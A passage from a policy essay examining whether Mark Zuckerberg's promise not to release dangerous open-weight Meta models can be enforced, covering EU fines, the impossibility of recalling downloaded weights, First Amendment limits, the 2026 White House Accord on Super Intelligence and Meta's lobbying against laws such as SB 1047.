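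The European maximum fine is larger than the $4 billion gain, but Meta would pay it, and other people own most of Meta. For Zuckerberg to lose $2 billion through his stake, the fine would have to be about $14.9 billion, or 7.4 per cent of Meta's revenue. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, already allows fines of up to 10 per cent of revenue. But regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under that act, less than 2 per cent of what it could have imposed.

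These penalties are more useful than the comparison suggests because lawyers and safety staff inside Meta can tell Zuckerberg that a release would be illegal, and some employees who would go along with a bad decision won't take part in an unlawful one. A small fine could also come with an investigation that exposed the internal test results, which might hurt his reputation more than the fine would.

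A penalty cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded. At two bytes per parameter, Muse Spark Open is about 1.6 terabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection could download in under four hours. The Commission could order Meta to take down its page, and websites might remove their copies, but the Commission has no way to find every copy on private hard drives.

Officials would therefore have to act before a company publishes a model. In Europe, Article 52 gives them some chance to do so, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It is less clear that the Commission could order Meta to withhold a model it had not yet put on the market.

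An American law against publishing certain weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Courts can sometimes stop a dangerous publication, but an order against one publisher does little once another has published the same information. A ban on releasing weights would have the same problem if a Chinese company had already released the weights of an equally dangerous model.

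### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner. He then circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly also helped shape the text.

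The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The Accord originally had no timetable, but in early December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Meta is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

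These dates make parts of the promise easy to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask Meta who its auditor is, and the meeting would give its directors a set time to take up the role Zuckerberg offered them in August. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so Meta could hire one on 31 December and publish a model in January without waiting for a report. The controls that Duball describes are meant to monitor models and stop them from breaking into computer systems. They don't limit what Meta may publish, so an auditor could find no fault with them even if Meta was about to release dangerous weights.

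Nobody can enforce the Accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary and Trump called them "morally binding". Zuckerberg could withdraw without a change in law or shareholder approval. Withdrawing would hurt his standing with a president who took credit for the deal, but only while the president cares about it.

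*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the Accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A federal law that required audits would add a check on Meta if it left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place. If it overrode both state laws, it would also remove their penalties for a company that breaks its own framework.

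### Does he want a law that binds him?

Meta has spent heavily to influence AI law. It spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that covered many subjects besides AI. In 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and the press reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That is 65 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, so Meta is presumably more worried about future state laws than about SB 53 itself.

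Meta doesn't oppose every AI law, but in 2024 it fought SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its stated objection was that legal risk would discourage developers from opening even useful models, and many people with no stake in Meta agreed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets Meta write its own rules, and Meta called that law a positive step.

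In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month". He also rejected a fixed review timetable for every model and proposed that labs give the government copies of new models while still training them, so that officials could find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. This proposal has merit because the government would learn about a dangerous model earlier than it would under either state law. But officials who found a serious danger could only ask Zuckerberg to delay the release, because the proposal would give them no power to stop it.

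Zuckerberg's rejection of a law against releasing dangerous models could suggest that he doesn't mean to keep his promise. If he sincerely intended never to release such a model, he would lose little from the law, which would also restrain his American competitors and make his promise believable. On this view, he probably rejects the law because he expects to want the freedom to release a dangerous model.

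Zuckerberg's opposition to SB 1047 or the European code is only weak evidence of bad faith, because a person can intend to keep a promise and still distrust whoever would enforce it. Regulators might set the threshold too low, take a year to correct a mistake, or favour companies that sell closed models. A law could also restrict American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Zuckerberg has given versions of several of these reasons, and they fit his general view that concentrated power is the greater danger.

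Zuckerberg's objection to delay has less force against a narrower law. Suppose Congress prohibited publishing a model's weights only if an outside laboratory had retrained a copy and found that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Meta could still offer the model on its own servers the same day, so American customers would not have to wait. Zuckerberg accepted in 2024 that some models should stay closed. The law would enforce that limit, but he would no longer decide when a model had reached it. If he thought the laboratory would get it wrong, he could propose a better judge. If he worried that Chinese models would fill the gap, he could propose a clause that lifted the ban once equally capable models were widely available. He has not proposed a law of that kind, and the Accord he drafted puts no limit on publishing weights.
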